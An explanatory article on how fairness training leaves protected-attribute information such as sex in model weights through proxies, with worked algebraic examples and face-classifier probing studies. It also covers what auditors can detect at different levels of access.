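# How fairness training leaves protected-attribute information in model weights, and why this makes audits harder

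## Fairness training, protected attributes and what auditors can see

Machine-learning models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Models trained on records of past outcomes often produce worse results for one group of people than for another. Fairness training reduces this difference by changing how a model learns, which requires a record of the group each person in the training data belongs to. In many of the best-known methods, nobody enters an applicant's race or sex when the finished model makes a decision. But that information has already helped set the model's weights, the numbers that turn an application into an answer. An auditor trying to trace its effect on the weights has no input labelled "race" to test.

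A protected attribute, written Z below, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age, where the law or a fairness goal restricts decisions based on it. A proxy is an unprotected feature that is correlated with Z. In the table below of ten invented loan applicants, Z is sex and the proxy is a career break of more than a year.

| Applicant | Sex (Z) | Career break | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
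| A | man | no | yes | approve |
| B | man | no | yes | approve |
| C | man | no | yes | approve |
| D | man | no | no | approve |
| E | man | yes | no | refuse |
| F | woman | no | yes | approve |
| G | woman | no | yes | approve |
| H | woman | yes | yes | refuse |
| I | woman | yes | no | refuse |
| J | woman | yes | no | refuse |

The lender approves applicants who have not had a career break and refuses everyone else. Sex is not an input to this rule, but three of the five women had a break and only one of the five men did, so someone who saw only the career-break column could guess the applicant's sex correctly seven times out of ten.

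Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Here the lender approves four of five men (80%) and two of five women (40%), a gap of 40 percentage points. Equalised odds means equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so it takes repayment into account. Among the people who would repay, the lender approves all three men but only two of three women (100% against 67%). Among those who would not, it approves one of two men and neither woman (50% against 0%). The rule fails both tests. (In real lending the repayment column has holes in it, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid.)

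Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. They objected that a lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the table, approving I and J while still refusing H raises the women's approval rate to 80%, but both new loans go to people who will default. Approving H and I instead satisfies both criteria. They also objected that when groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, while equalised odds always permits one.

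A model whose only input is the career-break column can't make either repair, because E, H, I and J have identical entries in it. It can close the gap only by giving all ten people the same answer. To do better, it needs another feature that separates the refused women from the refused man. The underlying difficulty is that a model without access to Z can favour one group only through features that partly reveal Z.

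### Where developers intervene

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, sort the methods by stage. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by altering the recorded labels of borderline cases. In-processing changes the training procedure. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model. Of the 341 publications they had collected by July 2022, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with 70 combining more than one. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show how often banks or employers use each method.

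*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) divides in-processing methods into those that act on the model's outputs and those that act on its representations. A representation is the vector of numbers a network computes internally for an input, usually at its last layer before the output.

The most direct way to act on outputs is a fairness penalty. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a task loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. A fairness penalty is a term added to that loss which grows with the gap between groups:

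*total loss = task loss + λ × gap*

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Developers measure the gap in different ways. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, square the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the loan table gives (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. They gave this term a negative weight, which rewards the gap, to create unfair models for their simulated audits. Other penalties instead measure the statistical dependence between predictions and Z. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets and found that one such penalty, HSIC, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

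Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula for the gap with a second network, the adversary. Training teaches the adversary to predict Z from the model's outputs or internal state. At the same time it teaches the model to do its task while making the adversary fail:

*model's loss = task loss − α × adversary's loss*

The minus sign means that the model's loss falls when the adversary's errors grow, and α sets the weight of this effect. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the method this general form in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, with a correction to the update step. Their adversary receives the model's output layer and, for equalised odds, the true label as well. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, follows the same design, and its adversary works from the predictions alone. An adversary that receives only the output does not directly constrain what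 the hidden layers contain.

### Z in training, no Z at decision time

The training data must include each person's sex for a penalty to compute the gap between men and women, or for an adversary to learn to predict sex. The training program takes in features, outcomes and the protected attribute Z, and produces a function of the features alone. The resulting model is group-blind, meaning that it does not receive the protected attribute as an input when it makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls training methods of this kind "disparate learning processes".

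Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a tutorial for another open-source toolkit, shows this split in code. The training command takes the sensitive attribute as a separate argument, but the prediction command does not. However, the tutorial's example leaves the sex column in the ordinary features, so the trained model is not group-blind. Zhang and his co-authors write that the model usually has access to Z, though it need not. The method leaves the choice to withhold Z to the developer, so an auditor should start by reading the list of inputs.

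In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, fairness training removes the outcome gap between groups by using Z as an input. They drew Z as a coin flip, 0 or 1, and gave the model Z together with a noisy measurement *u* whose average is one unit higher when Z is 1. Ordinary training produced a score of about 0.7*u* + 0.7Z. Training against an adversary, with demographic parity as the goal, produced 0.6*u* − 0.6Z + 0.6. The weight on Z became negative because subtracting Z from *u* removes the part of *u* that depends on the group, so *u* − Z has the same distribution in both groups.

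In this example, anyone can see from the formula that the model uses Z. If the developer removes Z from the inputs, the cancelling has to come from other features that predict Z. It is then spread over many weights, none of which is labelled "sex".

Group-specific thresholds, the post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues proposed, are the opposite case. The lender keeps the model's score but applies a different cutoff to each group, so it must know each applicant's Z when it decides. The toolkit Fairlearn includes a version of this method and prints the cutoffs. In its worked example, on hospital readmissions, a woman whose score is above 0.110 always gets the positive label, and a woman between 0.096 and 0.110 gets it with probability 0.371. For men the main cutoff is 0.104. An auditor can see from this output how sex enters the decisions, without a probe or a retrained model.

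That openness has a legal price. Fairlearn's developers warn that separate cutoffs might count as disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. (Its counterpart, disparate impact, is a neutral practice that harms one group more without justification.)

### What "information in the weights" can mean

The claim that a trained model "still contains" race or sex can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

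The weakest claim is that Z is decodable. To test it, a researcher takes the finished model's representations of people whose Z is known and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from them. If the probe beats chance on people it was not trained on, Z is decodable. On the loan table, even a model that internally computes only "had a career break" meets this standard, because a probe can guess Z correctly for seven people out of ten, compared with five by chance. Fairness training aimed at outputs doesn't prevent this. The proofs by Zhang and colleagues cover only the model's prediction, which is independent of Z if training converges and a strong enough adversary does no better than chance. With a linear adversary, they guarantee only that the prediction has no linear relationship with Z. The layers underneath may still separate men from women clearly.

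A stronger claim is that decisions depend on what the model infers about Z. Influence here means how much decisions would change if the protected attribute, or the model's inference about it, were different. Lipton and colleagues argue that Z can have as much influence in a group-blind model as in any other. Suppose some function *g* recovers Z exactly from the other features, so that Z = *g*(*x*). Then any rule *f*(*x*, Z) that openly uses the protected attribute has an equivalent, *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which makes the same decisions without receiving Z. This equivalent rule could apply the same separate cutoffs for men and women without stating them. Lipton and colleagues concede that exact recovery is unlikely in practice, but they argue that partial recovery is common and that these methods depend on it, since they cannot close a gap without features that correlate with Z.

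To show that a protected attribute influences a model's decisions, an auditor has to change something and see whether the decisions change, but the result can be hard to interpret. In the loan table, switching an applicant's career break from "yes" to "no" flips the decision every time. But five of the six people without a break would repay, compared with one of the four with a break, so the column is both a proxy for sex and a real predictor of repayment. The flip alone cannot show which of these explains the changed decision. A probe cannot settle it either, because Z may be decodable from a layer even if the model's final step ignores it.

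The third claim, about privacy, is that an outsider could reconstruct the attributes of particular people in the training data. The evidence for this is an attack in which somebody with access to the model recovers applicant A's sex more accurately than they could for a similar person who was never in the data. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have extracted training data from models through an ordinary query interface alone, which is one reason firms resist giving auditors more access. A probe may be able to guess the sex of every new applicant from a model that reveals nothing about any individual in its training data. A model that has memorised a few unusual records can also reveal those people's attributes even when a probe can't guess the sex of new applicants.

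### What an audit might ask

Auditors most often ask how large the outcome gap is. To answer this, they need the model's decisions for a reasonable number of people and each person's Z, plus real outcomes if the criterion is equalised odds. They do not need to see inside the model because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The main limit is how many outputs the auditor can collect.

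New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, requires this type of audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes its rules, which require selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so for the women in the loan table it is 0.5. Auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so people who did not report theirs are left out of the analysis. This is a problem for a group-blind system, whose operator may never have asked for this information.

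A model still needs this measurement after fairness training. In the first run of Fairlearn's adversarial tutorial, a model trained for demographic parity gave the positive label to 98% of women and 48% of men. After tuning, the difference was still about 13 percentage points.

Measuring the gap cannot show whether the model uses Z. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this for every test that relies only on the joint statistics of decisions, true outcomes and Z, including demographic parity and equalised odds. Two models can agree on all of those statistics while the causal routes from Z to the decision differ in ways that most people would judge differently. The toy model above, for example, has a gap of zero even though its coefficient on Z is −0.6. If a model takes Z as an input, the auditor can change Z, hold everything else fixed and compare the outputs. A group-blind model doesn't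 take Z as an input, so the auditor has to vary proxies or intervene on the model's internals, and the results are ambiguous in the way the career-break column illustrates.

Auditors will find it hardest to establish what the fairness method changed, because they need to compare the model with the same model trained without the method. Zhang's toy example provides both versions. The −0.6Z term in the finished model looks like a handicap for one group when seen alone, but like a correction when compared with the original +0.7Z. An auditor who has only the finished model can't make that comparison.

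It can be easy for a developer to train a comparison model without the fairness method. In AIF360's adversarial method, for example, turning off the "debias" setting trains the classifier without an adversary. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can't do this. They would also need the training data, the code and enough computing power to run the training. Even then, a single comparison run may mislead, because the same data and procedure can yield models that behave differently, which Cen and Alur discuss as "model multiplicity". An auditor should therefore train several models with the method and several without it before attributing a difference to the method.

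### Levels of access

Which of these questions an auditor can take on depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The final answer to each query, such as approve or refuse | Measuring outcome gaps, if the auditor has Z |
| Scores | The number behind the answer, such as a repayment probability | Seeing near-misses and differences that the cutoff hides |
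| Activations | The numbers inside the network for each input, including representations | Training a probe for Z |
| Weights | The trained model itself | Altering the internals and rerunning the model |
| Training data and code | The records, with Z if the developer kept it, and the program with its λ or α | Training a comparison model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) has its own names for these kinds of access. It uses "black-box" for access that lets an auditor send queries and see outputs, "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" for access to everything in the trained system, including weights. It calls access to training data, code and documentation "outside-the-box". The rows from decisions to weights are cumulative, since an auditor who has the weights can compute the activations, scores and decisions.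 Access to data and code is granted separately. A developer can share all the weights and keep the training records private, and an auditor with only the records cannot query the model.

Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. They argue that it is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the specific model that people will face, whereas data or code alone are compatible with many models. Their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that a black-box audit cannot reveal what developers intended or how they worked, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. Black-box access is roughly enough to measure an outcome gap, but even white-box access is not enough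 to measure the effect of a fairness penalty, because one model's weights do not show what model the developer would have got without the penalty.

Auditors seldom get the access described in the last row. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that researchers and regulators agree on the need for data access but lack the tools and rules to secure it. Time is also short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which covers general-purpose models rather than lending, reports that outside reviewers get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. An auditor who wants comparison models has to complete every training run in that time.

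## Hiring and admissions models that infer gender from other features

In a model with only two inputs, anyone who has the weights can see how fairness training changed them. Lipton and colleagues built such an example from 2,000 invented job applicants, each with some years of work experience and a hair length. The women average 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women have longer hair. The training labels are the imaginary employer's past hiring decisions, which depended on experience alone, so the employer hired men much more often than women.

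They trained a hiring model on these records with a method that Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Constraints* (2015). The method fits a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts everyone whose score is above zero. Training optimizes the weights for accuracy while limiting how far the score and the protected attribute, Z, rise and fall together, as measured by their covariance. When Z has only two values, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average score. The finished model receives experience and hair length, but not sex.

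This model hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women whose experience would have got them the job under the old practice, and accepted several long-haired men who would have been rejected before. Lipton and colleagues grant that no employer would knowingly feed hair length to a hiring model. On a real application form, the proxy would be something less conspicuous, such as a career break.

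The theory suggests that a better training method would have produced much the same decisions.

### Why separate cutoffs are the most accurate route to parity

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives the best rule for pretrial detention when the decision maker knows which group each defendant belongs to. Each defendant has a probability *p* of committing a violent crime if released, and detaining anyone is treated as being as bad as *c* violent crimes. Detention is worthwhile exactly when *p* is above *c*, so without a fairness requirement the best rule is one cutoff for everybody. If the rule must also detain the same share of each racial group, the best rule has a separate cutoff for each group.

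A hiring example with eight invented applicants illustrates the proof. The four men have a 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 chance of doing the job well, and the four women have a 0.8, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 chance. An employer who wants as many correct decisions as possible hires everyone above 0.5, which means three men and one woman.

Demographic parity requires the employer to hire equal numbers of men and women here. The employer should hire from the top of each list, since replacing a stronger man with a weaker one leaves the hiring rates unchanged and loses accuracy. Rejecting the man at 0.6 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 (0.6 minus 0.4), and hiring the woman at 0.45 lowers it by 0.1, so hiring two of each loses 0.3. Hiring three of each would lose 0.5, and hiring one of each would lose 0.8. The best fair rule therefore hires two of each. A cutoff of 0.7 for men and 0.4 for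 women produces this result, but no single cutoff for both groups does.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same form of rule for equal false-positive rates, but with different cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues extended the result to partial parity, which only requires the employer to keep the gap between the groups within a limit. Both proofs assume that the decision maker knows everyone's true probability, but no real employer does.

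### Copying the cutoffs without Z

Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote their rule in a revealing way. They assumed that a person's group can be worked out from the visible features *x*, by some function *g*, so the best rule under parity is:

*decide yes if p(x) ≥ t_g(x)*

Here *t* is the cutoff for the group that *g*(*x*) returns. This is the rule *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) again, with the cutoffs filled in. If the developer deletes the column for sex but the form still asks for "Mr" or "Ms", *g* infers sex from the title instead and no decision changes. A flexible enough group-blind model, trained for accuracy under parity, is likely to learn this rule because no rule that satisfies parity is more accurate.

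A perfect stand-in for Z is a special case, and an easy one to catch. One reviewer of the paper by Lipton and colleagues for the 2018 NeurIPS conference thought that a practitioner would probably check for it before training. More often the features only hint at Z, and Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best group-blind rule for that situation. They traded error against a measure of the gap between groups, with λ as the exchange rate. In hiring terms, the optimum is:

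*hire if P(good worker | x) > c + λ × (P(man | x) − k)*

The number *c* is the ordinary cutoff and *k* is a fixed reference point. With *c* and *k* both at 0.5 and λ at 0.2, an applicant who is certainly a man faces a cutoff of 0.6, one who is certainly a woman faces 0.4, and one whose form gives no clue either way faces 0.5. The group-blind rule uses the same formula as the open group-specific cutoffs, but with an estimated probability of being a man in place of the known group. If the model receives Z, that probability is always 0 or 1, so only the two group-specific cutoffs remain.

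The difference affects people whose gender is inferred incorrectly. A woman whose application is scored as 90% likely to be a man's faces a cutoff of 0.58, instead of the 0.4 she would get under an openly group-specific rule. Her cutoff would have been 0.5 without any fairness adjustment, so the correction meant to help women makes it harder for her to be selected.

Menon and Williamson also turned the formula into a training method. The developer trains one logistic regression to predict the outcome and another to predict Z, then combines their outputs. On a German credit dataset, with being over 25 as the protected attribute, this was generally competitive with the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues. A developer who used Menon and Williamson's method would find it hard to deny having built an age predictor, because the second regression is one. The covariance method combines both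 tasks in a single set of weights, so there is no separate age predictor to identify.

Later theory generalized the result. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, showed that when a model predicts a number, such as a salary, the best group-blind prediction under demographic parity depends on the ordinary prediction and an estimate of the hidden group. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, found the same structure when the goal is equal true-positive rates. The sign of their correction term is the best guess of a person's group, and its size reflects how certain that guess is. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives cutoffs that vary from person to person for several protected attributes at once.

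Divol and Gaucher also proved that the disorder in the hair-length experiment is unavoidable when the best unconstrained predictor violates demographic parity and the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty. Under those conditions, every group-blind predictor that satisfies parity must rank some weaker candidate level with or ahead of a stronger one of the same sex. A model that receives Z can avoid this by shifting a whole group up or down while keeping the order inside it. The proof holds for any training method, but it applies to exact parity, and most developers settle for less than that.

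### A two-weight example, worked in full

The smallest case in which a constraint puts weight on an irrelevant proxy needs two features and some school algebra. Let *x*₁ be work experience, *x*₂ a feature with no bearing on the job, and Z sex, with the higher value for men. All three are standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlations are:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *x*₁ and Z | 0.3 |
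| *x*₂ and Z | 0.6 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.18 |

The last figure is the product of the other two (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18), so the two features are correlated only because each is correlated with sex. The label to predict is *x*₁.

The model's score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and least-squares training picks the weights that minimize the average of (*x*₁ − score)². Without a constraint, it picks weights of (1, 0), which reproduce the label exactly, and the score does not depend on *x*₂.

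Now require zero covariance between the score and Z. Because the variables are standardised, their covariances equal their correlations, and the requirement becomes:

*0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −0.5w₁*

The old weights fail this test, since they give a covariance of 0.3. Any acceptable score must be a multiple of *u* = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. Finding the best multiple takes two more numbers:

*variance of u = 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 1.07*

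*covariance of x₁ and u = 1 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.91*

The average squared error is then 1 − 2 × 0.91*w*₁ + 1.07*w*₁², which is smallest at *w*₁ = 0.91 / 1.07 = 0.850. That makes *w*₂ = −0.425, so the constrained weights are about (0.85, −0.43). The two contributions to the covariance cancel, since 0.3 × 0.850 and 0.6 × 0.425 both equal 0.255. The error has risen from 0 to 0.226.

The feature *x*₂ had a weight of exactly zero before the constraint was added, and it carries no information about experience beyond what it reveals about sex. Its new weight of −0.43 depends entirely on the correlations with Z, not on the label.

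The constrained score, 0.85*x*₁ − 0.43*x*₂, equals *x*₁ minus 0.754 times the best linear guess of Z from the two features, which is 0.198*x*₁ + 0.564*x*₂. So even this tiny model estimates the applicant's sex and subtracts points in proportion. The estimate doesn't appear in the model's output, and one of its two terms is merged into the weight on experience, which drops from 1 to 0.85.

A woman with *x*₁ = 1 (well above average in experience) and *x*₂ = 1 (more typical of men) scores 0.43, while a woman with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = −1 scores 0.94. The less experienced woman gets more than double the score because her value for the irrelevant feature, *x*₂, is more typical of women.

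If the model could use Z, the best score with zero covariance would be *x*₁ − 0.3Z. Its error is 0.3² = 0.09, and it ranks the women among themselves purely by experience. Without Z, the error rises to 0.226. In this example, the ratio between the two errors depends only on how well the features predict sex. They account for 39.8% of the variance in Z, and 0.09 / 0.398 = 0.226. If they predicted sex perfectly, the error would fall back to 0.09. If the developer deleted *x*₂ and kept only experience, the only score with zero covariance would be the same number for everybody. Hou and Zhang likewise trace the loss of accuracy from group-blindness to errors in predicting the hidden attribute. They add that a group-blind classifier may lose any useful predictive power under very strict fairness limits.

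Zero covariance equalises the groups' average scores, but not necessarily the share of each group that clears an employer's cutoff. Zafar and colleagues found that these shares converged on their datasets as the covariance shrank, but they had no exact formula linking the two.

### Graduate admissions

Hair length strongly predicts sex in the invented data, and few real features predict it as well. Lipton and colleagues therefore ran the same method on about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The records include country of origin, research interests and test scores, and faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar.

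The reviewers had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so there was no gap to correct. Lipton and colleagues created one by relabeling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. This simulated a history of biased decisions while keeping the applications real. The experiment is therefore evidence about the training method, not about discrimination at the university.

They fitted three logistic regressions on the features without gender. The first predicted the altered admission labels, the second predicted the same labels under the fairness constraint, and the third predicted gender. The gender model had an AUC of 0.59, meaning it gave a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This small improvement over guessing came from patterns such as differences between countries in the share of women among applicants.

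Even so, the constrained model used it. Borderline applicants tended to gain if their records looked more typical of women and to lose if their records looked more typical of men, whatever their actual gender. The constraint, which was meant to make up for discrimination against women, turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and 5 of those 43 applicants were women.

Five people is a small number, and a different random choice of altered labels might well have given three or eight. More importantly, openly separate cutoffs can't produce this outcome if the women's cutoff only moves down.

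Lipton and colleagues also compared the constrained model with an ordinary logistic regression followed by separate cutoffs for men and women. They scored both on the p-% rule, which is the impact ratio written as a percentage. At equal accuracy, separate cutoffs reached 78.3% and the constrained model 77.6%. The direction of that difference matches the theory, but 0.7 of a percentage point is too small to persuade many universities to change method. Both fall just short of the 80% guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. On this data, the stronger argument for separate cutoffs concerns which applicants each method disadvantages. Lipton and colleagues found similar results on five public datasets.

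They conclude that an institution that wants to treat groups differently in order to equalise outcomes should do so in the open.

### The case for group-blind models

That conclusion assumes the institution is free to use separate cutoffs. US employment law (*Unlawful employment practices*, govinfo) forbids refusing to hire someone because of that person's sex or race, and a man who missed the higher of two printed cutoffs could cite that cutoff as evidence of discrimination. Another reviewer of the paper by Lipton and colleagues saw this as the crucial issue. If there are settings where group-blind training is lawful and separate cutoffs are not, group-blind training might be the best option available there, and showing that it performs worse than a forbidden alternative proves little. Lawyers also disagree about where discrimination begins. Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) disputes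 the assumption that taking race into account while building a model already counts as discrimination.

Zafar and colleagues designed their method with this law in mind. They say it avoids both disparate treatment and disparate impact because the model does not use the protected attribute at decision time. Whether that is right depends on what counts as "use". The two-weight model never receives Z, but it subtracts a multiple of its best estimate of Z from every applicant's score.

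A practical reason to use a group-blind model is that many decision makers lack the data needed to apply separate cutoffs to each group. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) gives the example of racial data that only a regulator holds. The regulator and a lender could use cryptography to train a group-blind model together without showing each other their records. Separate cutoffs would also require the racial data for every loan application, and repeating the procedure each time would probably not be feasible.

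Separate cutoffs aren't always more accurate either. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) tested a training method that solves a series of reweighted classification problems. Adjusting a finished model's decisions reduced the gap until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the training method made at a comparable gap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. Moving cutoffs can't correct a mediocre model's ranking, but training with the fairness goal can change it.

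Zafar and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the women whom the constraint harmed. In one version of their method, the developer names people in the training data whom the unconstrained model accepts, and the method finds fair weights that still accept all of them. On a census income dataset and a bank's marketing records, this version protected the chosen people by accepting more people from both groups, and it was less accurate than the basic method at the same level of parity. A developer could use it to protect every woman in the training set, but it doesn't guarantee the same protection for future applicants. It also can't restore the ranking within each group, which Divol and Gaucher showed to be impossible under exact parity.

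Where an institution knows everyone's group and may lawfully use it, openly setting cutoffs by group looks better in nearly every respect. A lender that may not ask about race can't do this, and its realistic alternative to a group-blind correction is often to make no correction.

### From two weights to a deep network

The worked example is clear because the weight on *x*₂ starts at exactly zero, so any other value must come from the constraint. A deep network has no such baseline, because it learns its own features from inputs such as the pixels of a photograph. Even without a fairness penalty, it may separate men from women because that helps with its task. Adding the penalty could strengthen that distinction, weaken it or put it to a new use, and the algebra of two weights gives no way to predict which.

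The general theorems don't settle the question either, because they describe the best possible function of *x*, which real classifiers learned from data may not reach. A reviewer pressed Lipton and colleagues to say this plainly. Training a linear model under a covariance limit is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a solution that is better only than nearby ones, but training a deep network might.

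Even a network that reached the best group-blind rule could compute it in many ways. The theorems require its decisions to vary with the probability that the applicant is a man, but no layer has to hold that probability as a separate quantity that a probe could find. The theorems also don't establish how strongly Z would show up in the representations compared with a network trained without the penalty. Answering these questions requires experiments on trained networks, and researchers have run some of them on face classifiers.

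## Face classifiers trained with a fairness penalty

A network can satisfy demographic parity in two ways. Its last layer might carry no information about the protected attribute Z, so no decision could depend on Z. Or its last layer might separate the groups sharply, which lets the network treat each group differently until their rates of positive decisions are equal. An audit of outcomes would give the same result for both networks. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of face classifiers to see which of these happens. For nearly every task they tried, a stronger fairness penalty made the groups easier to tell apart inside the network.

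### The penalty and what it leaves free

Each classifier answers a yes-or-no question about a photo, such as whether the person is smiling. The network computes a raw score *f*(*x*) for the photo *x*, and the answer is yes if the score is above zero. With sex as Z, the penalty is again a squared gap between two averages:

*penalty = (average of σ(f(x)) over men − average of σ(f(x)) over women)²*

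Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which turns a raw score f into a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. Averaging within each group keeps the larger group from dominating. Squaring the gap between the averages penalizes it in either direction, and penalizes large gaps far more than small ones. The program computes the averages on batches of 64 photos, so Lohaus and colleagues gave each batch roughly the same mix of groups as the whole dataset.

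The penalty uses average scores because the share of yes answers in each group jumps when a score crosses the cutoff and stays flat in between, which gives training no slope to follow. As with the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues, the averages can match even when the shares of yes answers differ. Suppose four men have predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and four women have 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.65. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but with a cutoff of 0.5 three men and only one woman get a yes. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) reports the same problem on real photos, where a gap penalty reliably brought the average scores together but left a relatively large gap in the decisions.

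The penalty restricts the representation even less. Most of the experiments use ResNet50, a standard image network whose last layer turns a photo into 2,048 numbers, written *z*. The output head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results with a constant:

*f(x) = w·z + b*

The penalty depends on *z* only through this one sum. *z* can change in 2,047 independent directions without changing the sum, so the network can store anything along them, including sex, without increasing the penalty.

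Information about sex can also enter the sum, as long as it cancels out. Suppose *z* has two numbers: a task signal *t*, whose average is 1 higher for women, and *g*, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. With a weight of 1 on each, the score is *t* + *g*. If *t* has the same spread in both groups, the score has the same distribution for men and women. The penalty is then zero, even though *g* records sex perfectly. This matches the toy example of Zhang and colleagues, except that the network computes Z from the photo instead of receiving it as an input.

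### Why the network gains from telling the groups apart

A network that is free to hold Z might still not do so. The reason to expect it lies in the slope of the penalty, which determines how training moves each person's score. Write *D* for the men's average minus the women's. A small increase in one person's raw score changes the penalty at this rate:

*for a man: 2D × σ(1 − σ) / number of men*

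*for a woman: −2D × σ(1 − σ) / number of women*

One of the tasks is to predict whether human annotators labeled a face "attractive". Women get more yes answers on this task, so *D* is negative, and the penalty pushes every man's score up and every woman's score down, whether or not the current answer is right. The push is strongest for borderline photos, because σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 at a predicted probability of 0.5 and less than 0.05 at 0.95.

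When a man's photo and a woman's photo both have a predicted probability of 0.5, the penalty pushes their scores in opposite directions. These pushes largely cancel if the photos have the same representation, because they must then get the same score, but both can take effect if the representations differ in a way that tracks sex. The task loss penalizes any change that makes the predictions worse. After seeing their results, Lohaus and colleagues suggested that the natural compromise is to move the scores nearest the cutoff and leave the confident ones mostly unchanged.

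The network could also reduce the penalty by ignoring every feature that correlates with sex, but on this task that would make it much less accurate. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 40 percentage points between men's and women's rates of the "attractive" label, so features that reveal sex are among the most useful for predicting the label. Divol and Gaucher note that, in theory, the best group-blind predictions also rely on an estimate of Z. Training might not find those predictions, however.

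### Probing 72 pairs of attributes

The photos came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Lohaus and colleagues picked nine of the labels, including "male", "young", "smiling", "attractive" and "eyeglasses". They used each label as the task and each of the other eight as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For every pair, they trained networks at twelve values of λ, the penalty strength, from 0 to 30.

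They then froze each finished network and trained a logistic regression probe on its last layer. The probe is linear, like the network's own output head, so if it can predict Z, the output head could use Z in the same way.

A large λ can make a network give nearly everyone the same answer, which satisfies parity but makes the network useless. Lohaus and colleagues excluded these networks. For example, if always giving the more common answer was right 60% of the time and the network trained without the penalty was right 80% of the time, a penalized network had to be right at least 65% of the time to be kept.

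For each pair, they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to test whether the probe's accuracy rose with λ. Twelve networks allow 66 two-way comparisons. Tau is the share of these in which the network with the larger λ has the more accurate probe, minus the share in which it has the less accurate one. It is 1 if accuracy rises with every increase in λ and around 0 if there is no upward or downward trend.

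Tau was positive for 71 of the 72 pairs. It was statistically significant at the 5% level for 62 of them, with a tau above 0.49, which requires at least 50 of the 66 comparisons to go in the expected direction. The one negative result was far from significant (p = 0.64). If λ had no effect, about four of the 72 tests would be significant by chance, split between rises and falls. The tests aren't independent because they share photos and labels, but this pattern is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

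For the task "attractive" with sex as the protected attribute, the fairness penalty raised the probe's accuracy from roughly 90% to 98%. The network trained without the penalty already separated men from women quite well, and the penalty made the separation clearer. An auditor who saw only the 98% figure couldn't tell how much of it was due to fairness training.

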